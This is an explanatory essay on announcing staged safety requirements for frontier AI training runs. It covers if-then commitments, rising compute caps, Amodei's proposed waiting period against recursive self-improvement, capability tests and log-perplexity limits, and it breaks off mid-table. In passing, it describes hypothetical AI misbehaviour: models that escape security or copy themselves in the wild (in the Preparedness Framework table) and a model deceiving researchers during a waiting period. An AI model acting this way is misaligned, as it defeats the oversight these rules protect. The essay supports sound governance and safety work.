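# Announcing Safety Requirements in Advance for Successive Frontier AI Training Runs

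## What a staged safety requirement is

A staged safety requirement is a rule under which AI developers must do more to make their models safe, or to show that they are safe, as those models become more capable. Developers know what the later stages will involve before they reach them. A schedule is a set of these requirements for future training runs, announced in advance and stricter at each step. It can be part of a company's own policy, an agreement between companies, or a law.

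The idea is about three years old in AI. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described an early version called "responsible capability scaling." Under this approach, a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each one, and prepares to stop work if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for a more ambitious standard, shared by all the leading developers, that would require each to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds.

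These schedules apply to frontier training runs, which train models intended to match or exceed the most capable existing ones. How a run proceeds determines at what points a requirement can apply and how early the developer needs to know about it.

### How developers make a frontier model

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a deliberately simplified account of how a model is developed in a post that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. A company builds a large computer, uses it to train a model to predict a very large body of data, and then applies other techniques to draw out the abilities the model has learned.

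The prediction phase is called pretraining. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Nobody programs the resulting abilities into the model, and Pachocki stresses that OpenAI could not tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of predictive accuracy. A developer therefore starts a run without knowing exactly what the model will be able to do.

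Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For some tasks the reward is based on human preferences; for mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer. Developers usually alternate between this training and testing until the model meets their specifications, then use it inside the company, provide it to customers, or both. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders see very little of the internal use. But a model can do damage even if it is never sold, and the UK government lists leaks, theft and harm during internal use among the risks. A rule-maker can therefore set a requirement to fall due before pretraining starts, between the two phases of training, before the first internal use, or before release.

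Whichever moment the rule-maker picks, much of the run is hard to change by then. Chips are the clearest example. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. In the same article, Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations would take at least 200,000 of them. Such a run would have occupied roughly half the company's chips for three months, leaving fewer for its customers and other experiments. Companies have bought many more chips since then, so the absolute numbers are out of date, but a company still has to decide well in advance to set aside such a share of its computing power, and the data centres have to exist first.

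Safety work has its own lead times. Holden Karnofsky, who in 2023 helped develop the ideas behind several company safety policies, gives an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A developer that wants a model to know nothing about chemical or biological weapons might remove that material from the training data. It has to finish doing so before the run, because repeating a run to take out a little more would probably be very costly. Other safeguards depend on research that may not be finished in time. When Karnofsky wrote, getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably, without refusing nearly everything, was an open problem with no set date for a solution.

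A stricter rule can also take effect while work is under way. OpenAI reported that it began requiring its strictest security safeguards for all work involving its Astra models after determining that the models might have a critical level of cyber capability. Some training and evaluation jobs already met the requirement, but a significant number did not and stayed paused until staff could move them to compliant computing environments.

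### The five parts of a schedule

Five parts make up a schedule, and two schedules that look alike can differ in any of them.

1. The trigger is the date, quantity or measured capability at which a step begins to apply. The quantity might be the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which the European Union's AI Act uses to pick out the models with the heaviest duties.
2. The requirement is what the developer has to do, or show, at that step.
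3. The notice is the time between the announcement of a step and the start of the first run that has to meet it.
4. The change rule lays down who may alter a step after its announcement, in which direction, and how late.
5. The enforcer is whoever checks compliance and can act on a breach. This may be a company's board, a group of companies, an outside auditor or a state.

To count as "staged", a requirement must also have at least two steps still to come on the day it is published, and the later step must be stricter than the earlier one.

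An invented schedule makes this easier to handle. Its figures are round numbers chosen for convenience, and nobody has proposed them.

| Step | Trigger (operations used in training) | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁷ | The developer publishes the results of tests for dangerous capabilities before release. |
| 2 | 10²⁸ | As in step 1; in addition, an outside evaluator repeats the tests before the developer uses the model internally. |
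| 3 | 10²⁹ | As in step 2; in addition, outside reviewers accept a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe enough) before the run begins. |

An imaginary standards body publishes all three steps on 1 January 2027, for runs that begin on or after 1 July 2027. The body may tighten or loosen any step, but a change does not affect runs that begin within six months of its announcement. A national regulator inspects training records and can fine a developer that breaks the rules.

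Suppose a developer plans a run of 10²⁸ operations for July 2028. It has eighteen months' warning that an outside evaluator will have to test the model after training and before its first internal use. That gives it time to find the evaluator, build secure access for them and schedule the test. For a run of 10²⁹ operations, it knows that it will need a safety case but not what the reviewers will accept.

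Real proposals often lack one or more of the parts. Pachocki's post calls for a first limit on development, to be followed by others, but he did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* (2026) noted. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as the Carnegie Endowment primer described it in 2024, had triggers but no requirements. It defined the capability levels that would call for action but left the company to decide case by case which safeguards each level needed.

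### Flat standards, pauses and licences

A flat standard applies the same requirement to every run it covers. If the invented schedule consisted of step 1 alone, the same requirement would apply to a run of 10²⁷ operations and to one a hundred times larger. A legislature can announce a flat standard years ahead, so advance notice doesn't require staging. Staging lets the legislature set light requirements for today's models and much stricter ones for later models without writing a new rule each time.

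A developer can pause work because it has reached a step and cannot meet the requirement, which is how the UK government's 2023 document treats a pause. A developer can also pause without having reached such a step. OpenAI says that in September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". A company can decide on this kind of pause in a day, and its competitors need not follow.

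Under case-by-case approval, or licensing, an authority decides on each run or model individually. OpenAI leaned toward this approach in 2023. *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that independent review before training future systems might at some point be important, and *Governance of superintelligence* described an agency that could restrict deployment and set security levels. Such an authority can use everything it knows at the time of the decision, but the developer may commit a large share of its chips before learning whether it has approval. Licensing and staged requirements overlap, since an authority can publish its approval criteria in advance, and step 3 of the invented schedule, where reviewers have to accept a safety case, is already partly a licence.

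### Karnofsky's if-then commitments

A schedule most resembles an if-then commitment, which is a promise to put specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified capability, and to delay deployment or development if the safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky works through one case in detail in his primer. The capability, which he calls a tripwire, is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. He adds in the notes that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months but no relevant expertise, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent.

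If a model has that capability, the developer may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. A developer that can't meet these conditions should neither deploy nor store the model, which in practice probably means pausing once there are warning signs.

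Nobody can test for the tripwire directly, since the ideal experiment would involve making weapons. Developers instead use easier tests, such as biology and chemistry questions, and argue that a model that does poorly on them is still far from the tripwire. Karnofsky also recommends a buffer, so that safeguards are required once tests suggest the capability is near. Roughly this happened in 2025, when, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons.

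Karnofsky claims that if-then commitments help developers build roadmaps. A company that expects the tripwire capability in a certain number of years can work backwards and give its teams the people and money to have the safeguards ready by then. His best example is Anthropic, which said that its security, red-teaming and other safety teams had "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety level in time. He also notes that OpenAI's framework discusses roadmapping. The evidence is thin, because it comes from the companies themselves, and a company worried enough to write such a policy might have hired the same people without it. Still, Anthropic's statement describes hiring before the capability arrived, which is what we would expect if Karnofsky is right. The roadmap also depends on the accuracy of the company's forecast, because an if-then commitment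 specifies the safeguard but not when it will be needed.

In terms of the five parts, an if-then commitment is a single step whose trigger is a capability. Several such commitments, published together for rising levels of capability, form a schedule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes close to this. OpenAI promises not to deploy models that cross its measured thresholds until it has built sufficient safeguards, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels, each tied to specific operational commitments. A schedule based on dates contains no if-then commitments.

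The rule for changing the requirements is the weak part of most voluntary versions. Karnofsky allows for an "escape clause" that would release a developer if a competitor that had not made the commitment came close to building more capable models. He does not expect voluntary promises to keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities in the long run, and wants regulation to take over once the practices have matured.

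### Three hard cases

A policy that spells out only the next safety level is an if-then commitment that falls just short of a schedule. Anthropic's policy in 2024 was of this kind. It described the next level and promised to define further ones later. Under such a policy, a developer can prepare for the coming model but doesn't know what the one after will require. The policy becomes a schedule once the company publishes the level after next.

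A law whose fixed duties start on different dates is harder to classify. A statute might require developers to report incidents from January, secure their models from July and test them from the following January. If all three duties apply to the same developers, a run that starts in August faces more requirements than one that started in March, and both developers could read this in the statute beforehand. The law then meets the definition, with dates as triggers. After the last date, however, it is a flat standard that applies the same three duties to models of any capability. If the dates apply to different groups, such as model developers first and hospitals later, no group's requirements get stricter, so there is no schedule.

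The third case is a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to improve its successors' capabilities. If the wait is three months for every model, it is a flat standard. A rule-maker could turn it into a schedule by lengthening the wait as models improve. The distinction matters because some critics of staged limits prefer delays. In a comment on Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Zach Stein-Perlman ranked "deployment lags" second only to caps on computing power as ways to slow AI progress, and put limits on the models themselves well below both. One of his reasons is that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. A schedule with demanding later steps requires such evidence, but a waiting period ends after a set time without it.

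### Planning certainty and lock-in

People who favour schedules expect them to tell developers what a later run will have to satisfy early enough to buy, hire and do research accordingly. Others fear lock-in, in which an early standard persists after better knowledge would justify a stricter or different one. Bengio and colleagues call the more general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

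Both effects come from keeping a rule fixed, and the change rule determines how strong each one is. Suppose that in 2028 researchers find that the tests in step 2 of the invented schedule miss an important danger. The standards body announces better tests, but runs that begin in the next six months still use the old ones. If the protected period were two years, developers could plan much further ahead, but the faulty tests would apply to new runs for two years. With no protected period, the better tests would apply immediately, and a developer that had already booked its chips and its evaluator would have to start again.

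Some requirements are more likely than others to become outdated. Karnofsky warns that many of the tests and safeguards people worked on in 2024 "could look ill-conceived" after another year or two of learning. He also observes that strong security for model weights helps against many threats, including, he thinks, some that nobody has identified yet. If a developer is told in 2027 to protect its weights against well-resourced thieves by 2029, that work is unlikely to be wasted, whereas work to pass a particular biology test by 2029 might well be.

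## Schedules tied to dates, waiting periods and training compute

A safety requirement can be tied to a date (for example, protecting model weights by 2029), to the number of operations in a training run, or to the number of days since training ended. Developers can forecast each of these triggers fairly well, and nobody has to test a model to see whether the requirement applies. But none of the triggers measures danger. A date arrives whether or not models have improved since the rule-maker chose it, and the same number of operations tends to produce a more capable model each year.

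The trade-off is clearest when a schedule uses only dates. Suppose a legislature requires outside tests for every run that begins on or after 1 January 2029. Developers would know the date years ahead and could book evaluators. But if progress is faster than the legislature expected, several generations of dangerous models may go untested before then. A developer could also avoid the tests by starting its largest run on 31 December 2028. Two proposals from online forums address part of this problem by combining the date with the size of the run.

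### Compute caps that rise by the calendar

One of these proposals has two thresholds, the Frontier and the Horizon. Above the Frontier threshold, state or international inspectors oversee the run. They test for dangerous capabilities at several points during training, using a fixed share of the run's computing budget, and can pause the run if the model is becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place. The developer can appeal. Above the Horizon threshold, a developer may not train a model unless a supermajority of an expert board finds its safety mechanisms adequate and every country in the agreement consents. Both thresholds rise slightly every day.

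The proposal doesn't say how fast the cap would rise. Suppose it rises by 0.3 percent a day, which roughly triples it in a year. Starting from 10²⁷ operations on 1 January 2027, the cap would reach 2 × 10²⁷ around 20 August. A developer that wants a run of that size can look up the date, and would have to wait about another month for each extra 10 percent of compute.

Daily increases are meant to avoid a sudden jump in the size of training runs when a pause ends. If a cap stays fixed for two years while companies triple their computing power each year, they can start runs nine times as large as before on the day the cap ends. AI policy writers call this unused capacity a compute overhang. Daily increases let developers use the same capacity in small steps, so people can examine each slightly larger model before the next one.

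This works only while the cap stays in force. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) reports that training compute for top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years, an average of about 4.5 times a year. If companies kept adding capacity at that rate under a cap that tripled annually, they could train models with 2.25 times the compute the cap allowed after two years, and 3.4 times after three. If governments then abandoned the cap, training compute could still jump, though by less than after a freeze.

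The other forum proposal, *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, follows a yearly cycle. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Developers first register their plans with a regulator, including how they expect the model to behave and what would make them halt the run. On 1 January the regulator raises the maximum size, and training begins. The regulator treats all models that arrive by 30 June as if they had arrived together and tests them for six months. On 31 December it approves for sale those that behave as expected and show no evidence of deception or other unsafe behaviour. Developers may train models two or three generations behind the frontier without oversight.

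The common deadline is meant to remove a reason to race. A company that cuts corners to finish its run in January still gets approval in December, together with a competitor that finished in June. The plan also gives safety researchers a year with each approved generation. A fixed tempo, with a record of approvals behind it, is intended to make a temporary halt less likely to become permanent. Overhang is also a concern, because a company with many idle chips could scale up a new algorithmic idea all at once.

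A developer can use such a calendar to plan much of its work. If its run takes 90 to 100 days, as GPT-4's reportedly did, it finishes pretraining in early or mid-April and has 80 to 90 days left for reinforcement learning and its own tests. It also knows when it can start selling the model if the regulator approves. But it doesn't know which tests the model will have to pass, because the regulator keeps updating them and may keep some secret. If no model of the new size passes, the regulator also postpones the next increase until some do.

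The plan is meant to hold back larger training runs until researchers have studied the current generation of models and built tests from it. But if the cap rises every January, the larger runs start one day after the regulator approves the current models, so researchers would be building the new tests while developers trained the models that have to pass them. A two-year cycle would fix this but slow progress. The plan does not specify the pace or whether the regulator may change thresholds with notice.

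Readers of the plan mostly worried about algorithms. One wrote that a company just below the cap might find a method that needs 10 to 100 times less computing power, and would then be tempted to use the resulting model internally without applying for approval. The author concedes that the plan doesn't directly regulate algorithmic progress, mainly because a regulator can probably count operations and run existing tests but may not be able to recognise an important new algorithm. The same reader expected the regulator to impose an unlimited pause as models approached superintelligence, since by then any of them would be at least somewhat dangerous. The plan's rule for postponing the next step would allow such a pause, which would defeat the purpose of a published schedule.

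### Fixed thresholds and efficiency gains

Existing law has used simpler triggers, each with a single compute threshold. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and a former US executive order required developers to report on models above 10²⁶. Each is a flat standard on its own, but a rule-maker could create a two-step schedule by using both thresholds and attaching stricter duties to the higher one.

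Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want governments to be able to halt large training runs, prefer compute to capability tests as the main trigger. Tests for dangerous capabilities can't catch dangers that nobody has thought of. Both sides can count compute, and a regulator can act on it before the capabilities exist. They also mention proposals to limit hardware, such as a limit of 10²⁰ operations per second for a computing cluster. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours, so a regulator that only noticed finished runs would have very little time to intervene.

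A fixed compute threshold gives developers useful warning. If the compute used in a company's largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, the company needs about eighteen months to go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, and it knows its own growth rate better than any regulator does. It can also choose to stay just below the threshold.

As training methods improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect these improvements to make any fixed threshold outdated soon. The usual measure of the change is effective compute, the number of operations a developer would have needed to train an equally capable model with the methods available when the threshold was set. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a run of *C* operations *t* years later has an effective compute of *C* × *gᵗ*. The table shows the multiplier *gᵗ* for two assumed rates.

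| Years since the line was drawn | Efficiency gain of 3 times a year | Efficiency gain of 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 27 | 216 |

After two years at the slower rate, a developer using just under 10²⁵ operations can train a model that would originally have taken 9 × 10²⁵. At the faster rate the figure is 3.6 × 10²⁶, well above the former US threshold. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁵ after about 25 months at the slower rate, or 15 months at the faster one. A single multiplier is a simplification, since a new method may help a great deal with one kind of task and very little with another, but the overall downward trend in required compute is clear enough.

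Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and companies buy more of them, so ordinary developers begin to cross a threshold that once covered only the largest. Legislators have to lower the threshold as training methods improve if they want it to represent a constant level of danger, but raise it as developers use more compute if they want it to cover only the few most advanced. A law with a single threshold can't do both, and the choice depends on whether the legislature is worried about a particular capability, such as help with weapons, or about whatever the newest models turn out to do.

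The same calculation applies to rising caps. If a cap doubles each year while efficiency triples, the effective compute it permits grows sixfold each year. To limit that growth to a doubling, the regulator would have to lower the cap by a third each year. Under the proposal with daily increases, an international board of experts can vote to lower both thresholds through a very rapid formal process when someone discovers a way to train with less compute.

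For a developer, that provision makes the published dates much less certain. In the invented example where the cap rises 0.3 percent a day, if the board halves the cap after a discovery that halves the compute needed, the cap takes 231 days to double again. The run that could have started on 20 August 2027 then has to wait until early April 2028. A developer that knows the new method loses little, because it can reach the same capability with half the operations and start on the original date. A developer that doesn't know the method, perhaps because a competitor keeps it secret, has to wait or train a weaker model.

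Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, and point to the European Commission's power to amend its own without full parliamentary approval. The panel would use capability tests to decide how far to move the threshold, lowering it when a model matches the previous best performance with fewer operations. These tests can be simpler than tests used as the trigger, since they only have to measure general performance and need not detect every danger. But a compute threshold still can't stay accurate for long unless someone tests models.

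### What counts as one run

A compute threshold also needs a rule for which operations to count together. In the invented schedule, an outside evaluator has to test any model trained with at least 10²⁸ operations. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁷ operations to pretrain a model in 2027 and another 4 × 10²⁷ to train it with reinforcement learning in 2028. Each phase is below the threshold, but together they total 1.2 × 10²⁸, so the model needs the outside test only if the regulator adds them together.

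Adding them up means that this developer crosses the threshold halfway through its reinforcement learning. An outside test before internal use is still possible at that point, but the deadline for any requirement due before the run begins, such as a safety case, has already passed. The regulator could ask developers to declare the planned total before pretraining. That would work for a planned run, but not when a developer returns to a base model a year later because a new reinforcement learning method has made it worth improving.

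Continued training of old base models also makes the start date hard to define. The hypothetical rules cover runs that begin on or after 1 July 2027. A developer could pretrain a model in May 2027 and continue training it with reinforcement learning for years. If the run began in May, all of that training is exempt. If each new round of training counts as a new run, each must meet the rules then in force, and the developer loses the protection of having started under the old ones.

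A developer can also divide the work in less obvious ways, such as training a large model, having it write training data, and then training a smaller model on that data. The smaller run may be well below the compute threshold even though it depends on all the compute used for the larger one.

The forum proposal with daily increases tries to close these gaps by counting the entire causal history of a run. The total includes the base model, any models that may have generated some of the training data, the models that contributed to those, and so on, back to before September 2021. A developer can skip this accounting if it starts from random numbers and uses only data that it can prove existed before that month. The proposal also converts operations into a standard unit, because chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. A multiplication counts as 0.7 in a 4-bit format, 1.0 in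 an 8-bit format and 1.2 in a 16-bit format. A run with 10²⁸ multiplications would therefore count as 7 × 10²⁷ in the 4-bit format, below the threshold for outside testing, but as 1.2 × 10²⁸ in the 16-bit format, above it.

This definition is hard to evade by splitting a run, but it covers too much. A university that makes a small adjustment to a model trained with 10²⁸ operations inherits the full total, so its few hours of work would count as a frontier run. The data rule is also hard to follow. Much of what developers now collect from the web may have come from a model, and a developer has no way to find out how much compute a competitor used to train it. A minimum for newly added operations would exempt the university, but developers could then avoid the requirements by keeping each addition below that minimum.

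No definition of training covers what happens afterwards, when developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* lists this among its unsolved problems and raises the question of whether the regulator should approve how a model is used as well as the model itself. If so, the developer would have to state in its plans how much computing power customers and staff may use per task, which is much harder to forecast than the size of a training run.

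### Amodei's waiting period and Anthropic's trial

A waiting period avoids most of this counting, because it limits how soon a model may help to build the next one, not how large the model may be. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a rule on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One of its five principles for legislation was a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement".

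Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei describing it as a spectrum. At the mild end, companies have used models for years to filter data and make their chips' calculations more efficient. At the far end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should do it. He would separate the two with a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

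Anthropic is trying a shorter waiting period on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, but only for models that Anthropic has confirmed are safe to use internally, Mynavi News reported. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

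A wait could lengthen a development cycle by at most the wait's full length, which would happen if work on the next model stopped completely until the new one became available. The upper limits for cycles of 90, 120 and 180 days are as follows.

| Waiting period | Added to a 3-month cycle | Added to a 4-month cycle | Added to a 6-month cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 16% | 12% | 8% |
| 60 days | 67% | 50% | 33% |
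| 90 days | 100% | 75% | 50% |

The real delay is probably much smaller at present, because staff keep working during the wait and can still use the previous model. The company loses only the extra speed the new model would have given it. If research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *W* days delays research by about *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

There is some evidence on the size of *s*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. On the generous assumption that AI help explains the whole doubling and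 built up over three generations of models, each generation made research about 26 percent faster. A 14-day wait would then set Anthropic back about 3 days per generation, a 60-day wait about 12 days, and a 90-day wait about 19 days, or 2, 10 and 15 percent of a four-month cycle.

These estimates would rise quickly if models took over more of the research. In the extreme case, where the new model does all the work and its predecessor is of almost no use, the company loses the whole waiting period. A 14-day wait between the end of one model's training and the start of its work on the next would then limit a company to 26 generations a year. A 60-day wait would limit it to 6, and a 90-day wait to 4. A waiting period therefore causes little delay while people still do much of the research but a lot once models take over, which is sensible for a rule meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

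Amodei bases his own case for the 14-day wait on this extreme. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes him arguing that even a limited delay gives researchers more time to study a new model and stops that model from immediately improving the next one. Reece, a software developer, agrees that the wait would limit the "recursive" part.

Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that after six more generations of Anthropic's models, the company could no longer stop AI. Six waits of 14 days would then delay a catastrophe by 84 days, less than three months. He regards even this as optimistic, since six generations may be too many and he assumes no progress during the waits. By the formula above, six waits at today's pace would gain only about 17 days.

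His arithmetic treats the wait only as a delay. If researchers used the 14 days to discover that a model was deceiving them, and the company acted on it, the benefit would be far greater than 14 days. But that depends on what anyone can learn in two weeks, and neither Amodei nor Häggström offers evidence about that. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* gives the regulator six months to test each generation, while allowing that less might be enough if the tests became faster. Two weeks seems too short to study a new frontier model thoroughly, although it may be enough to notice a gross problem.

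The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days fares better under Häggström's assumptions, since six waits would add 360 to 540 days. But Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast", Common Dreams reported, and said nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. Amodei points out that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that alone waited close to the full 90 days might lose its whole lead. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. His argument is much stronger for someone who shares his estimate of the danger. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would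 stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Anthropic has accepted one larger delay, moving the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve the model's security and alignment. The delay is three times as long as the trial wait and probably hurts the company considerably more, because it holds up the main training run. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

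A developer under a waiting period knows the minimum wait before its run begins. It can plan safety studies for those days and have its capability researchers work on the older model. But it can't predict how long the wait will be two or three generations later. Amodei's proposal lets an agency extend the period but doesn't specify later lengths, and Anthropic hasn't published any either, so neither rule is a schedule yet.

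The start of the waiting period can also be unclear. Anthropic counts from the end of training, but developers often save and use intermediate versions of a model while training continues. If the rule applies only to the finished model, a version saved a week earlier might already be working on the model's successor. The rule also covers only models that advance the frontier, or in Amodei's proposed law those with "significantly greater capabilities". Somebody therefore has to measure the model first, perhaps by its log-perplexity (its average error in predicting unseen text), to decide whether the 14-day wait applies.

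## Schedules tied to measured capability

A schedule can also tie each step to what a model can do. This is the most direct trigger, because the danger comes from the model's abilities rather than the date or the amount of computing power used in training. If a legislature worries that models will help novices make pathogens, it can require strict safeguards for any model that gives such help. Better training methods make compute thresholds outdated, but a capability threshold still applies to a developer that reaches the ability with a tenth of the usual computing power.

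But somebody has to measure the ability, and nobody knows in advance when it will appear. Before setting aside chips for a planned run, a developer can count the operations it will use but can't tell whether the model will be able to break into a bank. Most company policies rely on tests for particular dangerous abilities. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed limits that would also use one general score, log-perplexity. Developers can forecast that score fairly well, but connecting it with any particular danger is much harder.

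### Tests for particular dangers

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, shows how a company can build steps out of such tests. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories, and the highest of the four ratings counted. It would deploy a model only if the rating, after safeguards, was medium or below, and would develop a model further only if the rating was high or below. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, a detailed commentary on the document, paraphrases the thresholds. The upper two levels come to roughly this:

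| Category | High (no deployment) | Critical (no further development) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Finds and develops attacks on valuable, well-defended targets without human help, or carries them out from a detailed plan | Develops attacks of the highest grade without human help, or devises and executes new ones from a general goal |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Lets an expert create a new threat, or a student with one introductory course create a known one | Lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone create a known one, or completes the whole engineering cycle when connected to equipment |
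| Persuasion | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
| Autonomy | Does open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step toward self-improvement | Survives and copies itself in the wild, escapes prevailing security, or does AI research with no human involvement |

OpenAI published both steps in advance, but the commentary argues that they may be too close together. It sees little difference between a model that helps a student with one introductory course and a model that helps anybody, since many people could get through such a course with a digital textbook and GPT-4. If that is right, a developer whose model has just reached "high" might have very little time to prepare for "critical".

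The wording also leaves much to the evaluator's judgment. The commentary rates GPT-4 low on persuasion, "maybe a 1.5", and leaves open whether it reached medium on weapons. It raises the questions of how many people a model would have to persuade, of what, and under which conditions. Without those details, two honest evaluators could put the same model on different sides of a threshold, and a developer couldn't plan for either result with much confidence.

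A poor test result is also weak evidence that an ability is absent. Testers have limited time and may never find the prompts or tools that make a model succeed. The commentary argues that no small team, however skilled, can find everything that internet users will find after release, so thresholds need a margin. Tests also can't separate a strong model from a stronger one once both get full marks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 percent on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 100 percent on ExploitBench.

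### Testing during the run

A developer that tests only the finished model may find that it has already built something its own policy forbids. OpenAI's 2023 framework therefore promised tests at every doubling of effective compute during a run. Anthropic had committed to testing at every fourfold increase, according to one commentary. Developers space the tests by multiples because models tend to improve by a similar amount with each doubling of compute.

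Suppose a run lasts 96 days at constant speed and ends with eight times the effective compute of the developer's previous model. It matches that model's compute on day 12, doubles it on day 24 and quadruples it on day 48. A developer that tests at every doubling would test on days 24, 48 and 96, while one that tests at every fourfold increase would test on day 48 and, presumably, again when the model is finished.

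If a dangerous ability emerges on day 18, the developer would find it on day 24 under the first rule and on day 48 under the second. If it emerges on day 54, the developer would not find it until day 96 under either rule. For those six weeks, the developer would be storing a dangerous model with security it had thought adequate for a harmless one. A rule-maker could shorten the gap by also requiring a test every two or three weeks.

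More tests take more time. A half-trained model has not gone through reinforcement learning, so testers have to give it some extra training before they can see what it might do. The commentary welcomes OpenAI's promise to push models to their limits at every doubling, and adds that keeping the promise would take time and money.

More frequent tests also wouldn't address the commentary's main objection to the "critical" threshold, which is that a developer that stops when its model becomes critical has already made a critical model. The commentary proposes that developers stop earlier, as soon as further training could plausibly take them over the threshold. In the invented run, that means deciding on day 48 about the model that will exist on day 96. The developer would need to forecast the model's abilities, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. Developers can forecast prediction error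 much better, by training small models with the same method and extrapolating.

### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An evaluator shows the model the first three words and records the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The evaluator does this for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results.

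For a text of *N* tokens *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*_N, the formula is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. *L* is the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*, so the logarithm of perplexity is *L* again, and "log-perplexity" and "cross-entropy loss" are two names for one number.

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25, the negative logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77. The perplexity is about 2.15, so the model does as well, on average, as if it were guessing among 2.15 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

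Pachocki often calls such a model a compressor. A program can use the model's predictions to store a text in less space, with fewer bits for tokens the model rated likely and more for those it rated unlikely, so better prediction is equivalent to better compression. At a log-perplexity of 0.76, the program needs about 1.1 bits per token.

### Pachocki's proposed limits

In the 22 November post, OpenAI published its log-perplexity values for the first time. The values are for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. OpenAI tests each model on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of the training data (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*). Pachocki gives the following values, and the perplexity column is calculated with the formula.

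| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
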